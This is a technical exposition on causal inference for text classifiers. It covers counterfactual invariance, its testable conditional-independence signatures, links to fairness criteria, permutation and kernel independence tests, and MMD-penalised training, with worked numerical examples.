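Any two rates p and q are compatible with monotonicity, so an experiment that reports only those rates can't rule it out. Effects in opposite directions in different groups contradict it. This happens among the men in the drug example, where treatment raises the recovery rate of those who would choose it and lowers the rate of those who would refuse it.

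### Rank preservation and additive noise

Rank preservation means that changing the attribute leaves everyone in the same order by score. If a member's comedy review would have the tenth-highest score in the club, so would that member's horror review. This pairs each comedy score with a horror score, which fixes the coupling. If the two score distributions are identical, equal ranks mean equal scores, and the model is counterfactually invariant. The assumption, which De Lara describes as "nothing more than choice", therefore turns interventional invariance into counterfactual invariance without any evidence about individual writers.

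An additive noise model is a stricter version of rank preservation, in which the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Scores between 0 and 1 don't fit this well, since a score of 0.9 cannot rise by 0.2. Texts have no natural order and can't be shifted by a constant. A researcher could shift a numerical representation of a text, but the result might not correspond to any text. Rank preservation is also hard to apply to labels, because thousands of "positive" reviews share the same rank.

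An experiment can refute additive noise, which requires the two score distributions to have the same shape. If scores vary twice as much for horror films as for comedies, the assumption is false. For continuous scores, rank preservation is compatible with any two distributions, but covariates can still contradict it. If the distributions are identical over the whole club, rank preservation requires every member's score to stay the same, so a change in the scores of any subgroup would rule out rank preservation.

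### Invertible mechanisms

A writing mechanism is invertible if, given the attribute and the other direct causes, only one value of the noise could have produced each text. An analyst who knew the mechanism's equation could work backwards from a review to the noise value, which represents the writer's exact state, then change the genre and calculate the review the same writer would have written.

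Knowing only that some invertible equation exists is not enough to verify invariance. The tone equals U in world A and U ⊕ Z in world B. Both equations are invertible, because the genre and the tone together reveal U, but only world A's classifier is invariant. Requiring the tone to increase with U for both genres would exclude world B.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend this requirement to outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. Using a suitable definition of "increasing", they prove that only one increasing mechanism produces the observed data for a given noise distribution. The proof requires outcomes that vary continuously and noise that is independent of the causes. Under these conditions, some increasing mechanism always fits the data, so the data can't contradict the assumption that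 the true mechanism is increasing.

Text does not vary continuously, and it is rarely invertible. Thousands of people with different tastes might write "Great film", and we cannot tell from the review what each of them would have written about a horror film. The researchers suggest smoothing data by adding a little random noise, but noise added to a review would contain no information about the writer.

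It is more realistic to assume that a few labelled features can be recovered from the outcome, but this is too weak to identify counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) assume that a photograph reveals a person's age, gender and whether their hair is grey. They prove that photographs and labels still do not determine how the same photograph would look if the person were older, even when the causal graph is known. By analogy, we could read the genre and star rating from a review and still not know how to rewrite it for another genre.

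### Data from several environments

Data from several populations can help if the writing mechanism is the same in all of them but the noise differs. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that three sufficiently different environments, one base and two auxiliary, are enough for counterfactual inference. For reviews, the environments could be three websites whose users differ in temperament but would write the same review given the same experience and temperament.

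Data from a second website could distinguish world A from world B. Suppose U is 1 for 70 per cent of its users. In world A, 70 per cent of reviews in each genre would be favourable, while in world B the rate would be 70 per cent for comedies and 30 per cent for horror films. This works only because both equations are invertible. Without that restriction, rates of 70 per cent for both genres could also come from a website where 40 per cent of users are always positive, 30 per cent are horror fans and 30 per cent are comedy fans, which would make the flip rate 60 per cent.

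Montagna and Locatello's theorem requires a smooth mechanism with a smooth inverse, independent noise terms and no hidden common causes, so it does not cover discrete text. They show that it is possible to detect from data when some of the noise did not vary between environments. In the simple film example, data could also contradict the shared equation. If 70 per cent of comedy reviews and 50 per cent of horror reviews on some website were favourable, no invertible equation for tone with independent U would fit.

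### A known generator or a protected input

If a computer program wrote the texts and the analyst has its random inputs, the analyst can produce the exact missing text by running the program again with the same random inputs and a different attribute. The artificial suffixes that Veitch and colleagues added to Amazon reviews work this way, and a language model could also serve as the program. The method works for discrete text, and the analyst can measure the flip rate by counting.

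For texts by people, the analyst would have to assume that the program imitates how each person's writing responds to the attribute. Differences between the program's reviews and real ones could contradict this assumption, but a close match would not confirm it, because programs for world A and world B produce the same reviews in the same proportions.

The remaining assumption is that the classifier uses only a part of the text that the attribute can't affect. Its input is then the same in both potential texts, so the flip rate is zero. This result doesn't require choosing a coupling, and it holds for discrete texts. An experiment can contradict the assumption if this part of the text has a different distribution in the two groups, but equal distributions do not confirm it, as the tone words in world B show.

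The order of events can provide a better justification. If film club members write a paragraph about their general taste in films before learning which film they will see, the assigned genre can't have influenced that paragraph. A classifier that reads only this paragraph is invariant to the assigned genre, no matter how much a different genre would have changed the rest of the review.

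## Which conditional independences must an invariant model satisfy?

A counterfactually invariant model can return "positive" more often for one value of the attribute than for another, because the attribute may be associated with other things that influence the text. The independence that every invariant model must satisfy therefore depends on the causal graph. If the text influences the label, the model's output must often be independent of the attribute across the whole dataset. If the label influences the text, the output must be independent of the attribute among texts with the same label.

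### Text that causes the label, and text that the label causes

Veitch and colleagues analyse two causal graphs. In the causal direction, the text X influences the label Y. For example, a model might read a product review X and predict Y, the number of customers who voted it "helpful". Customers read the review before they vote, so the arrow runs from X to Y. The attribute Z is the review's sentiment, and the developers find that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction.

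In the anti-causal direction, the label influences the text. Suppose a model predicts the star rating Y from the text X of a film review, and the attribute is the film's genre. The reviewer writes the text to express a verdict, so the causal arrow runs from Y to X. The model's developers find that replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the prediction.

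In both graphs, Z affects the text, and Z and Y may also be associated even though neither affects the other. One possible reason is confounding. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may give helpful votes more readily, so product type influences both sentiment and votes. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then have unusually high ratings, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

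### Splitting the text into three parts

A full causal graph of a review would need variables for topic, tone, writing quality and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text into three parts according to how each is related to Z and Y. The names in this table are informal:

| Part of the text | Causal direction | Anti-causal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part (Z does not influence it) | part → Y | Y → part |
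| Shared part (tied to both Z and Y) | Z → part → Y | Z → part ← Y |
| Inert part (no causal link with Y) | Z → part | Z → part |

In a product review, the unaffected part might be the statement that the shoes run small. The shared part might be the extra detail an enthusiastic customer adds, which also makes the review more helpful. Exclamation marks might belong to the inert part, if voters ignore them.

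A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the unaffected part. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists whenever Z is discrete, but it need not be a specific passage of the text. In world A of the two-word film reviews, where each person likes every film or none, the unaffected part is the tone word. In world B, where each person likes one genre and dislikes the other, changing the genre changes both words. The reviewer's taste stays the same, but we can only infer it from the two words together, since "good comedy" and "bad horror" both come from a comedy fan. A classifier that detects comedy fans would be invariant in world B, but in world A its output would change for every reviewer when the genre changed. The same texts can therefore have different unaffected parts, depending on how people write.

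### Open and blocked paths

An invariant model uses only the unaffected part, so its output is independent of Z whenever the unaffected part is independent of Z. We can check this in the graph by following every path between the unaffected part and Z, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path that carries an association is called open. Whether a path is open or blocked depends on the variables along it, according to rules known as d-separation.

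A variable is a collider if two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects. Any other variable leaves the path open unless we condition on it. Selection counts as conditioning, because everything in the sample has met the same selection criteria.

In the anti-causal graph, the paths from the unaffected part to the genre are:

- unaffected part ← stars ← common cause → genre
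- unaffected part ← stars → selection ← genre
- unaffected part ← stars → shared part ← genre

The first path exists if there is confounding and the second if there is selection. Both are open until we condition on the stars. The third is already blocked because the shared part is a collider on it. The stars are not a collider on any of the three paths, so conditioning on them blocks the first two and leaves the third blocked. Every invariant model therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, whether the association between genre and stars comes from confounding, selection or both.

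In the causal direction, the label is a collider on two of the three paths:

| Path | Without conditioning on Y | Given Y | Assumption that removes the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaffected part → Y ← shared part ← Z | blocked | open | purely spurious association |
| unaffected part → Y ← common cause → Z | blocked | open | no confounding |
| unaffected part → Y → selection ← Z | open | blocked | no selection |

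Without selection, only the first two paths can exist, and both are blocked unless we condition on Y. Every invariant model then satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, with or without confounding.

With selection, the third path is open, so we have to condition on Y to block it. Conditioning on Y would open the first two paths, so this works only if neither path exists. If there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious, every invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If confounding and selection are both present, the theorem gives no signature for the causal direction.

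### The two causal-direction cases in numbers

A model that returns "helpful" when a review contains practical details is invariant to sentiment if sentiment has no influence on whether the review contains them. Suppose that half of 1,000 reviews are positive and half are negative, and that half of each group contain practical details.

For the confounded case, suppose that 400 of the positive reviews are about books and 100 about clothing, while 100 of the negative reviews are about books and 400 about clothing. Half of the reviews in each of these four groups contain details. Customers find a review helpful if it contains details or is about a book. This gives 450 helpful positive reviews, of which 250 contain details, and 300 helpful negative reviews, of which 250 also contain details.

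For the selected case, there is no common cause. Customers find 80 per cent of the detailed reviews helpful and 20 per cent of the others, but the website deletes four out of five reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. The model then returns "helpful" at these rates:

| Case | Sentiment | All reviews | Reviews voted helpful | Reviews not voted helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Positive | 50% | 56% | 0% |
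| Confounding | Negative | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| Selection | Positive | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Selection | Negative | 70% | 80% | 20% |

In the confounded case, a helpful negative review is probably not about a book, so it probably got its votes because of its details. The model's rate therefore differs between negative and positive reviews among the helpful ones, although it doesn't differ overall. In the selected case, the deletions mostly remove reviews without details, which raises the model's rate for the remaining negative reviews. The same invariant model therefore satisfies only f(X) ⊥ Z in the confounded dataset and only f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in the selected one.

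### What "purely spurious" means

Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | unaffected part, Z.

Under this condition, someone who knows the sentiment and the unaffected part of a review learns nothing more about its votes from the rest of the text. The condition fails for the enthusiastic customer whose extra detail wins votes, because that detail still helps to predict the votes. The theorem uses the condition only for the causal direction with selection, because in the other two cases the path through the shared part is blocked without it.

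As written, the equation does not remove that path. Suppose the shared part is a single word that always matches the sentiment, and customers find a review helpful if it contains either practical details or the positive word. The sentiment and the presence of details together determine the vote, so the equation holds. But among helpful reviews, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones contain details, so the invariant model violates f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the shared part has no arrow to the label. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) uses the condition to exclude the shared part from the graph.

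### The general rule

Fawkes and Evans derive a rule that applies to other graphs too. If f is counterfactually invariant, then

f(X) ⊥ Z | S for every valid adjustment set S for Z and f(X).

The rule follows from two earlier results. A counterfactually invariant model is invariant given S for every choice of S, and if S is a valid adjustment set, invariance given S is equivalent to f(X) ⊥ Z | S. Unlike the proof by Veitch and colleagues, this argument doesn't need Z to be discrete, because it doesn't require constructing the part of X that Z doesn't affect.

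The graph shows which sets S are valid. S must block every path from Z to the output except the directed ones, on which all arrows point from Z towards the output. It must also contain no variable that comes after Z on a directed path, and no effect of such a variable. The directed paths must stay open because they carry the influence that an invariant model should lack.

Fawkes and Evans say their rule recovers all the independences in the theorem. In the anti-causal graph, the label is a valid adjustment set. In the causal direction without selection, the empty set is valid, which gives f(X) ⊥ Z. With selection, the label is an effect of the text, which lies on the directed path from Z to the output. The label is then allowed only if we draw the parts of the text as separate variables and the label depends only on the part that Z does not affect, as the purely spurious condition is meant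 to ensure.

A graph can have several valid adjustment sets, and an invariant model must satisfy the independence for each of them. In the restaurant model from the first section, the city affects the cuisine and the stars, which both affect the text. The only non-causal path from cuisine to text runs through the city and then the stars, so conditioning on either one blocks it. An invariant model's output must therefore be independent of cuisine within each city and within each star rating.

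### When the topic affects both the attribute and the text

Veitch and colleagues include no common cause of Z and the text in their two graphs, and they describe this as the main limitation of their paper. In the product example, this means assuming that the type of product influences the sentiment and the votes but not the wording, although people use different words for books and shoes.

Suppose we add the topic T to the causal-direction graph, with arrows T → Z and T → X. The path Z ← T → X → f(X) is open, so the empty set is no longer a valid adjustment set. The set {T} is valid because conditioning on T blocks this path and Z does not affect T. An invariant model must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | T.

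A model that returns "helpful" for every book review and "unhelpful" for every clothing review is invariant to sentiment, because a customer who disliked a book would still have reviewed a book. With the product mix from the confounding example, it returns "helpful" for 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones, but the two rates are equal within each topic. A developer who required equal rates overall would reject this model, and would have to stop any model from using the topic to predict votes. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary in such cases.

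When the text affects the label Y, as it does with votes, Y can't be part of the adjustment set, so conditioning on it doesn't help. In the anti-causal direction, where the label affects the text, a film's subject T might affect both its genre Z and the wording of its reviews X, while a separate common cause connects genre and the star rating Y. One non-causal path between genre and text then goes through the subject and another through the stars. We have to condition on both to block these paths, so an invariant model must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | T, Y. If nobody recorded the subject, this rule gives us no independence to test.

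### The same conditions in research on fairness

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms arrived at the same conditions under other names. If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, the correspondence is:

| Fairness criterion | Condition on the model |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The same output for each person, whatever the value of Z |
| Demographic parity | f(X) ⊥ Z |
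| Equalized odds | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first criterion. In one of its examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the car's colour charges members of that race more, even though its formula doesn't include race. In a linear version of the example, a formula that uses both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because it can subtract the effect of race on colour and recover how aggressively the person drives.

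The theorem of Veitch and colleagues implies that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity in the causal direction without selection, and equalized odds in the other two cases. They suggest treating counterfactual fairness as fundamental and using the causal graph to choose between the two statistical criteria, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

A failure of demographic parity may reveal little about discrimination. In the Berkeley admissions data, women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here if there is no confounding, so a failure of parity then refutes counterfactual fairness. But the violation could arise entirely from gender's influence on the choice of department, which the basic form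 of counterfactual fairness also counts.

### Does counterfactual fairness imply demographic parity?

The implication depends on ignorability, the assumption that the actual attribute is independent of the potential outcomes. A randomised trial guarantees this. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that ignorability rarely holds for fairness data, even when it is plausible for the whole population. Among law school applicants, it would mean that all the male applicants would still have applied if they had been born female, and that their grades would then have had the same distribution as those of the actual female applicants.

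They prove that, if ignorability holds in the population, all counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in a selected sample exactly when ignorability also holds in that sample. Data can sometimes rule out ignorability in the sample. The Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting income, includes everyone in a census extract who meets certain rules, such as working a positive number of hours. Women are about 48 per cent as likely as men to be included. Ignorability in the sample would require every kind of woman to be selected at about 48 per cent of the rate of her male counterparts. But women who meet the rules are certain to be selected, so their male counterparts would need a selection probability of about 2.1, which is impossible.

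A fair predictor can therefore violate parity. In the review example, the model that reads only the topic also violates parity, with rates of 80 and 20 per cent, even though it is invariant to sentiment.

### Does demographic parity imply counterfactual fairness?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. To show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, they assume that the unobserved background factors are independent of the protected attribute, which makes the empty set a valid adjustment set. To show the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, call its prediction a background factor, u, and define a second predictor that returns u. Background factors do not respond to the attribute in their causal model, so changing the attribute leaves the second predictor's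 output the same.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a prediction a background factor does not make it one. Silva, who co-wrote the original fairness paper, gives a counterexample in which everyone has two potential scores, X(0) and X(1), each normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The predictor standardises a person's actual score using the mean and standard deviation of their group. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

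Suppose someone's standardised score is 1.5, and ρ is the correlation between a person's scores under the two values of the attribute. With the other value, this person's score would have been 1.5ρ on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 1, the score would still be 1.5 and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the average would be 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.87. No experiment reveals ρ, because nobody has both scores. Assuming that the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same amount would set ρ to 1, but the conclusion would then depend on that assumption as well as on parity. In Silva's summary, strong causal assumptions allow parity to imply fairness.

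The two results are compatible because they concern different causal models. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they may choose which causal model to build, and they accept an earlier result that parity doesn't guarantee fairness when the model is fixed in advance. Their construction shows that if background factors and the attribute are independent, every predictor with parity is fair under some causal model that fits the data. Silva shows that the same predictor can be unfair under other models that fit equally well. World A and world B are such a pair. To verify fairness, we would need the predictor to be fair under every model that fits the data, so the construction cannot support the claim that parity is enough.

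Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter present a predictor that returns a person's charm, modeled as a fair coin flip, if the person is short, and the opposite value if the person is tall. They call this predictor counterfactually fair because everyone is equally likely to get a positive prediction at either height. But this is the exclusive-or model again, so changing a person's height would reverse their prediction. The definition by Kusner and colleagues compares the distributions of predictions for people with the same recorded data. It guarantees that each person's prediction would stay the same if their height changed only when the recorded data determine the prediction, and here charm was not recorded.

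Rosenblatt and Witter also ran algorithms from the original fairness paper on data about law students. They found no significant difference in one algorithm's predictions between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). The same test rejected parity for another algorithm (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), although it was supposed to be counterfactually fair. Silva replies that an algorithm is fair only relative to its causal model, so the failure may mean that the model was wrong. The result still illustrates how parity can serve as a check, because a predictor that violates parity can't be counterfactually fair if the background factors are independent of race and sex.

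### Causal context and the role of faithfulness

Anthis and Veitch take a position between the two sides. They argue that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a statistical criterion, but that the criterion depends on how the data came about:

- If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, the label contains measurement error, and the matching criterion is demographic parity.
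- If both a disease and a patient's social class affect who has a laboratory test, and the dataset contains only people who were tested, the matching criterion is equalized odds.
- If financial records and a protected attribute affect who becomes a bank's customer, and the dataset contains only customers, the matching criterion is calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X). People with the same prediction must then have the same chance of repaying a loan, whatever their group.

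For at least the first two criteria, one direction of the equivalence follows from the graph. Calibration also requires the predictor to keep all the relevant information from the unaffected part. A constant predictor is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated if repayment rates differ between the groups.

To show the converse, that the statistical criterion implies fairness, Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly and so excludes world B. They also assume that the association is purely spurious and that the protected attribute shares no cause with the other variables. Their equivalence therefore fits Silva's description of causal assumptions making up the difference between a statistical criterion and a counterfactual one.

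They also tested the correspondence on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute, introducing each kind of bias themselves. They trained a predictor that is counterfactually fair under their assumptions and measured how far it was from meeting each criterion:

| Bias introduced | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
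| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In every row, the criterion that the theory predicts has the smallest gap. The experiment started from a fair predictor, so it supports the claim that fair predictors satisfy the matching criterion. It did not test the converse, which would require searching for unfair predictors that satisfy the same criterion.

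## What does passing or failing an independence test show?

A model that fails an independence test is not counterfactually invariant, as long as the assumed causal graph is right and the result is not a false alarm. A pass shows much less, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference, and even a model that satisfies the independence exactly can have a high flip rate.

### A permutation test, step by step

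Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The attribute Z is the film's genre, comedy or horror, and Y is the reviewer's own verdict, favourable or unfavourable. The verdict influences the text, so an invariant classifier must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. An analyst can test this by shuffling the genres:

1. Split the reviews into two strata, favourable and unfavourable.
2. In each stratum, find the difference between the classifier's positive rates for comedies and for horror films. Add up the absolute differences.
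3. Shuffle the genres among the reviews within each stratum, leaving the verdicts and outputs in place, and calculate the sum again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
5. Count how many of the sums, including the original one, are at least as large as the original. Their share is the p-value, and the model fails if it is 5 per cent or less.

If genre and output are independent within each stratum, the real assignment of genres is no more likely than any of the shuffled ones. The original sum then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the largest 5 per cent, whatever the sample size. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of shuffle to compare a classifier's performance on two groups of people. It shuffles people with positive labels separately from those with negative labels, so the groups don't need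 equal shares of positive labels. Shuffling genres across the whole dataset would test f(X) ⊥ Z instead, and an invariant classifier could fail that test because comedies get better verdicts.

A permutation test checks whether two distributions are equal, but DiCiccio and colleagues warn that people often misuse it to compare averages. Suppose a model scores 100 horror reviews and 900 comedy reviews, and the two genres have the same long-run average score but standard deviations of 0.3 for horror and 0.1 for comedy. A permutation test on the difference in averages would reject about 36 per cent of the time. These rejections would correctly count as evidence against the signature, because the distributions do differ, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the model favours one genre. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error fixes this in large samples. The problem doesn't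 arise when the model has only two possible outputs, because the positive rate then determines the whole distribution.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

When the output is a score, a difference in averages can miss a dependence on the attribute. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions as wholes. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are, such as the Gaussian kernel

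k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. The squared MMD is

average similarity within the first group + average similarity within the second group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

Suppose every comedy review scores 0.5, while half of the horror reviews score 0 and half score 1, so both genres have the same average. With ℓ = 0.5, the average similarity is 1 within the comedy reviews, 0.57 within the horror reviews and 0.61 between the genres. The squared MMD is therefore about 0.35, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

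*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) explains that MMD separates every pair of different distributions if the kernel is "characteristic", as the Gaussian kernel is. The same paper describes how to turn MMD into a measure of independence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. HSIC is convenient when the attribute, such as the length of a review, has many values.

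An estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the analyst still needs a threshold. Shuffling provides one here too, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that this controls the false-alarm rate at every sample size. To test f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the analyst calculates the MMD or HSIC within each stratum of Y, adds up the results and shuffles within the strata.

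### Why the conditioning variable should be discrete

Shuffling within strata requires several reviews with the same value of the conditioning variable, as is the case with star ratings. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that, for any discrete conditioning variable, some tests keep a fixed false-alarm rate at every sample size and detect any dependence once the sample is large enough.

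If the analyst has to condition on a continuous variable, such as a film's exact budget, there may be no two reviews with the same value. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on tests in this setting. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent for every distribution in which the independence holds, it detects any given dependence at most 5 per cent of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random one time in twenty. The result requires a continuous conditioning variable, but the other two variables can be discrete, like a classifier's label and a film's genre.

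*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which the thirtieth decimal place of one variable affects two others. The two are independent given the exact value of the first variable. But an analyst who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place will find them strongly dependent and will think the first variable is unrelated to that dependence. For any real conditional dependence, one can construct a conditionally independent case of this kind that the test can't distinguish from it.

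Sutherland asks whether it would help to require only that the false-alarm rate for each distribution eventually falls to 5 per cent as the sample grows. It helps a little. For continuous variables, at any sample size, every such test still has some dependences that it detects barely more than 5 per cent of the time. But with enough data, some of these tests detect any given dependence more than 5 per cent of the time, and almost always detect those above a chosen strength.

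In practice, analysts add assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several, for example that the distributions change smoothly with the conditioning variable. If they do, the analyst can sort the data into bins by that variable and shuffle within each bin. The bins must be narrow. Suppose an invariant classifier's positive rate rises by one percentage point for each point of a critics' score from 0 to 100. In the bin from 60 to 80, the comedies average 72 and the horror films 68, so the classifier's positive rate is four points higher for comedies. With a large enough sample, the classifier would fail the test even though it is invariant. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer reviews in each.

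Shah and Peters propose predicting the output and the attribute separately from the conditioning variable, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This works if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. The method averages over the conditioning variable, so, as He and colleagues point out, it can miss a dependence that is positive at low values of that variable and negative at high ones. They also find that poor predictions are the main reason a popular family of kernel tests reports too many dependences. When such a test is used to check a signature, each false alarm leads to a wrong rejection of invariance.

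### An inconclusive result

Suppose the classifier returns "positive" for 310 of 500 favourable horror reviews (Z = 1), or 62 per cent, and 290 of 500 favourable comedy reviews (Z = 0), or 58 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so the four-point gap gives z ≈ 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.20, and the classifier passes the test.

This is weak evidence that the rates are equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 10 points. If the true gap were four points, a test on a sample of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The analyst would need about 2,350 texts per genre to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

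An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some margin, say five points, and checks whether the data rule that out. The usual method requires the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin. Here it runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the analyst has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the true rates were both 60 per cent, about 1,650 texts per genre would give an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within five points. If the true gap were four points, the same chance would require about 30,000 per genre. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) applies the same idea to whole distributions, using MMD as one measure of distance.

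Testing each stratum separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With one test for each of the five star ratings and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, an invariant model has about a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one. The procedure above avoids this by adding up the differences before shuffling, so there is only one test.

### What follows from each result

| Result | What follows if the causal graph is right | What remains open |
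|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | The model is not invariant, unless this is a false alarm | How many outputs flip, beyond a minimum |
| No significant difference | Little, unless the test had enough power to detect a relevant gap | Whether the signature holds, and the flip rate |
| Difference shown to be within a margin | The signature holds approximately | The flip rate |

Suppose we knew that the true rates for favourable reviews were 62 and 58 per cent. If the graph is right, genre is as good as randomly assigned within the stratum, so the limits for randomised groups apply, and the share of outputs that flip must be between 4 and 80 per cent. If both rates were exactly 60 per cent, the minimum would fall to 0, but the maximum would still be 80 per cent.

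### Noisy proxies and missing values

Analysts often have no direct measure of the attribute and use a proxy. Veitch and colleagues, for example, use a review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. Random errors in the proxy make a dependence look weaker. Suppose the two genres are equally common and a website mislabels 20 per cent of the films in each. A true gap of 10 percentage points then appears as a gap of 6, and the analyst needs almost three times as many reviews to detect it. Random errors don't create a dependence, so a failed test still counts against the model.

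The situation is worse if someone infers the attribute from the text. Suppose a program guesses reviewers' genders and tends to guess male when a review mentions football, but gender has no effect on whether people mention football. A model whose output depends only on such mentions is invariant to gender, but its output is associated with the guessed gender, so it fails the test.

A test also covers only the values and combinations that occur in the data. If no horror film in the sample received five stars, the five-star stratum contains only comedies. Shuffling their genres changes nothing, so the model passes there regardless of how it would treat a five-star horror review. Similarly, if an analyst groups reviews into short and long, a model that favours 400-word reviews over 300-word ones might pass because both lengths fall into the same group.

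### Can training for the signature make a model invariant?

A developer can go beyond testing a signature and train a model to satisfy it. Veitch and colleagues did this in 2021 by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

prediction error + λ × MMD penalty.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared two versions, marginal and conditional. The marginal penalty is the MMD between the outputs for the two values of Z, so it is zero when f(X) ⊥ Z. The conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs calculated separately for each label, so it is zero when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. According to their theory, the marginal penalty matches data in the causal direction with confounding, and the conditional penalty matches anti-causal data.

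All their experiments fine-tuned BERT, a language model that was standard at the time but is tiny by current standards. They used these datasets:

| Data | Attribute (Z) | Label (Y) | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews with altered words | An artificial suffix | High or low star rating | Conditional |
| Amazon reviews, helpfulness | Sentiment, from the star rating | Enough "helpful" votes or not | Marginal |
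| Amazon reviews, category | Sentiment, from the star rating | Whether the product has a "Clothing" tag | Conditional |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Whether a negation word is present | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Conditional |

The first experiment used the artificial suffixes described earlier. (The altered words were "the" and "a" according to the paper's main text, but "the" and "and" according to its appendix.) The researchers kept only the first twenty tokens of each review and selected the reviews so that Z and Y had the same value in 30 per cent of cases, which made the suffix useful for predicting Y. The conditional penalty gave the lowest flip rate, 1.4 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. The lowest flip rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and strong marginal penalties made the classifier much less accurate.

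The loss comes from the proportions in the data. A perfect classifier would return "positive" for 30 per cent of the reviews with one suffix and 70 per cent of those with the other. It would satisfy the conditional independence but violate the marginal one by 40 points. A classifier that returns "positive" equally often for both suffixes can be at most 80 per cent accurate on these data.

**Natural reviews.** In the other two Amazon datasets, the researchers roughly approximated the counterfactual text by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones, and the reverse. They again arranged the data so that Z and Y matched in 30 per cent of cases. The helpfulness dataset had about 58,000 training reviews and the category dataset had about 158,000. In both datasets, the matching penalty made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swaps. In the category data, the marginal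 penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty.

Veitch and colleagues call this effect strange, but it has a plausible mechanism. An accurate classifier would return "Clothing" for 30 per cent of the positive reviews and 70 per cent of the negative ones. To equalise these rates and stay as accurate as possible, it has to return "Clothing" more readily when a review is positive than when it is negative. It must therefore use the sentiment, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

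The researchers also tested the models on data in which the association between sentiment and label was weaker or reversed. The models trained without a penalty lost accuracy quickly, and did worse than chance when Z and Y matched in 80 per cent of the helpfulness data. Models trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer relied on the association.

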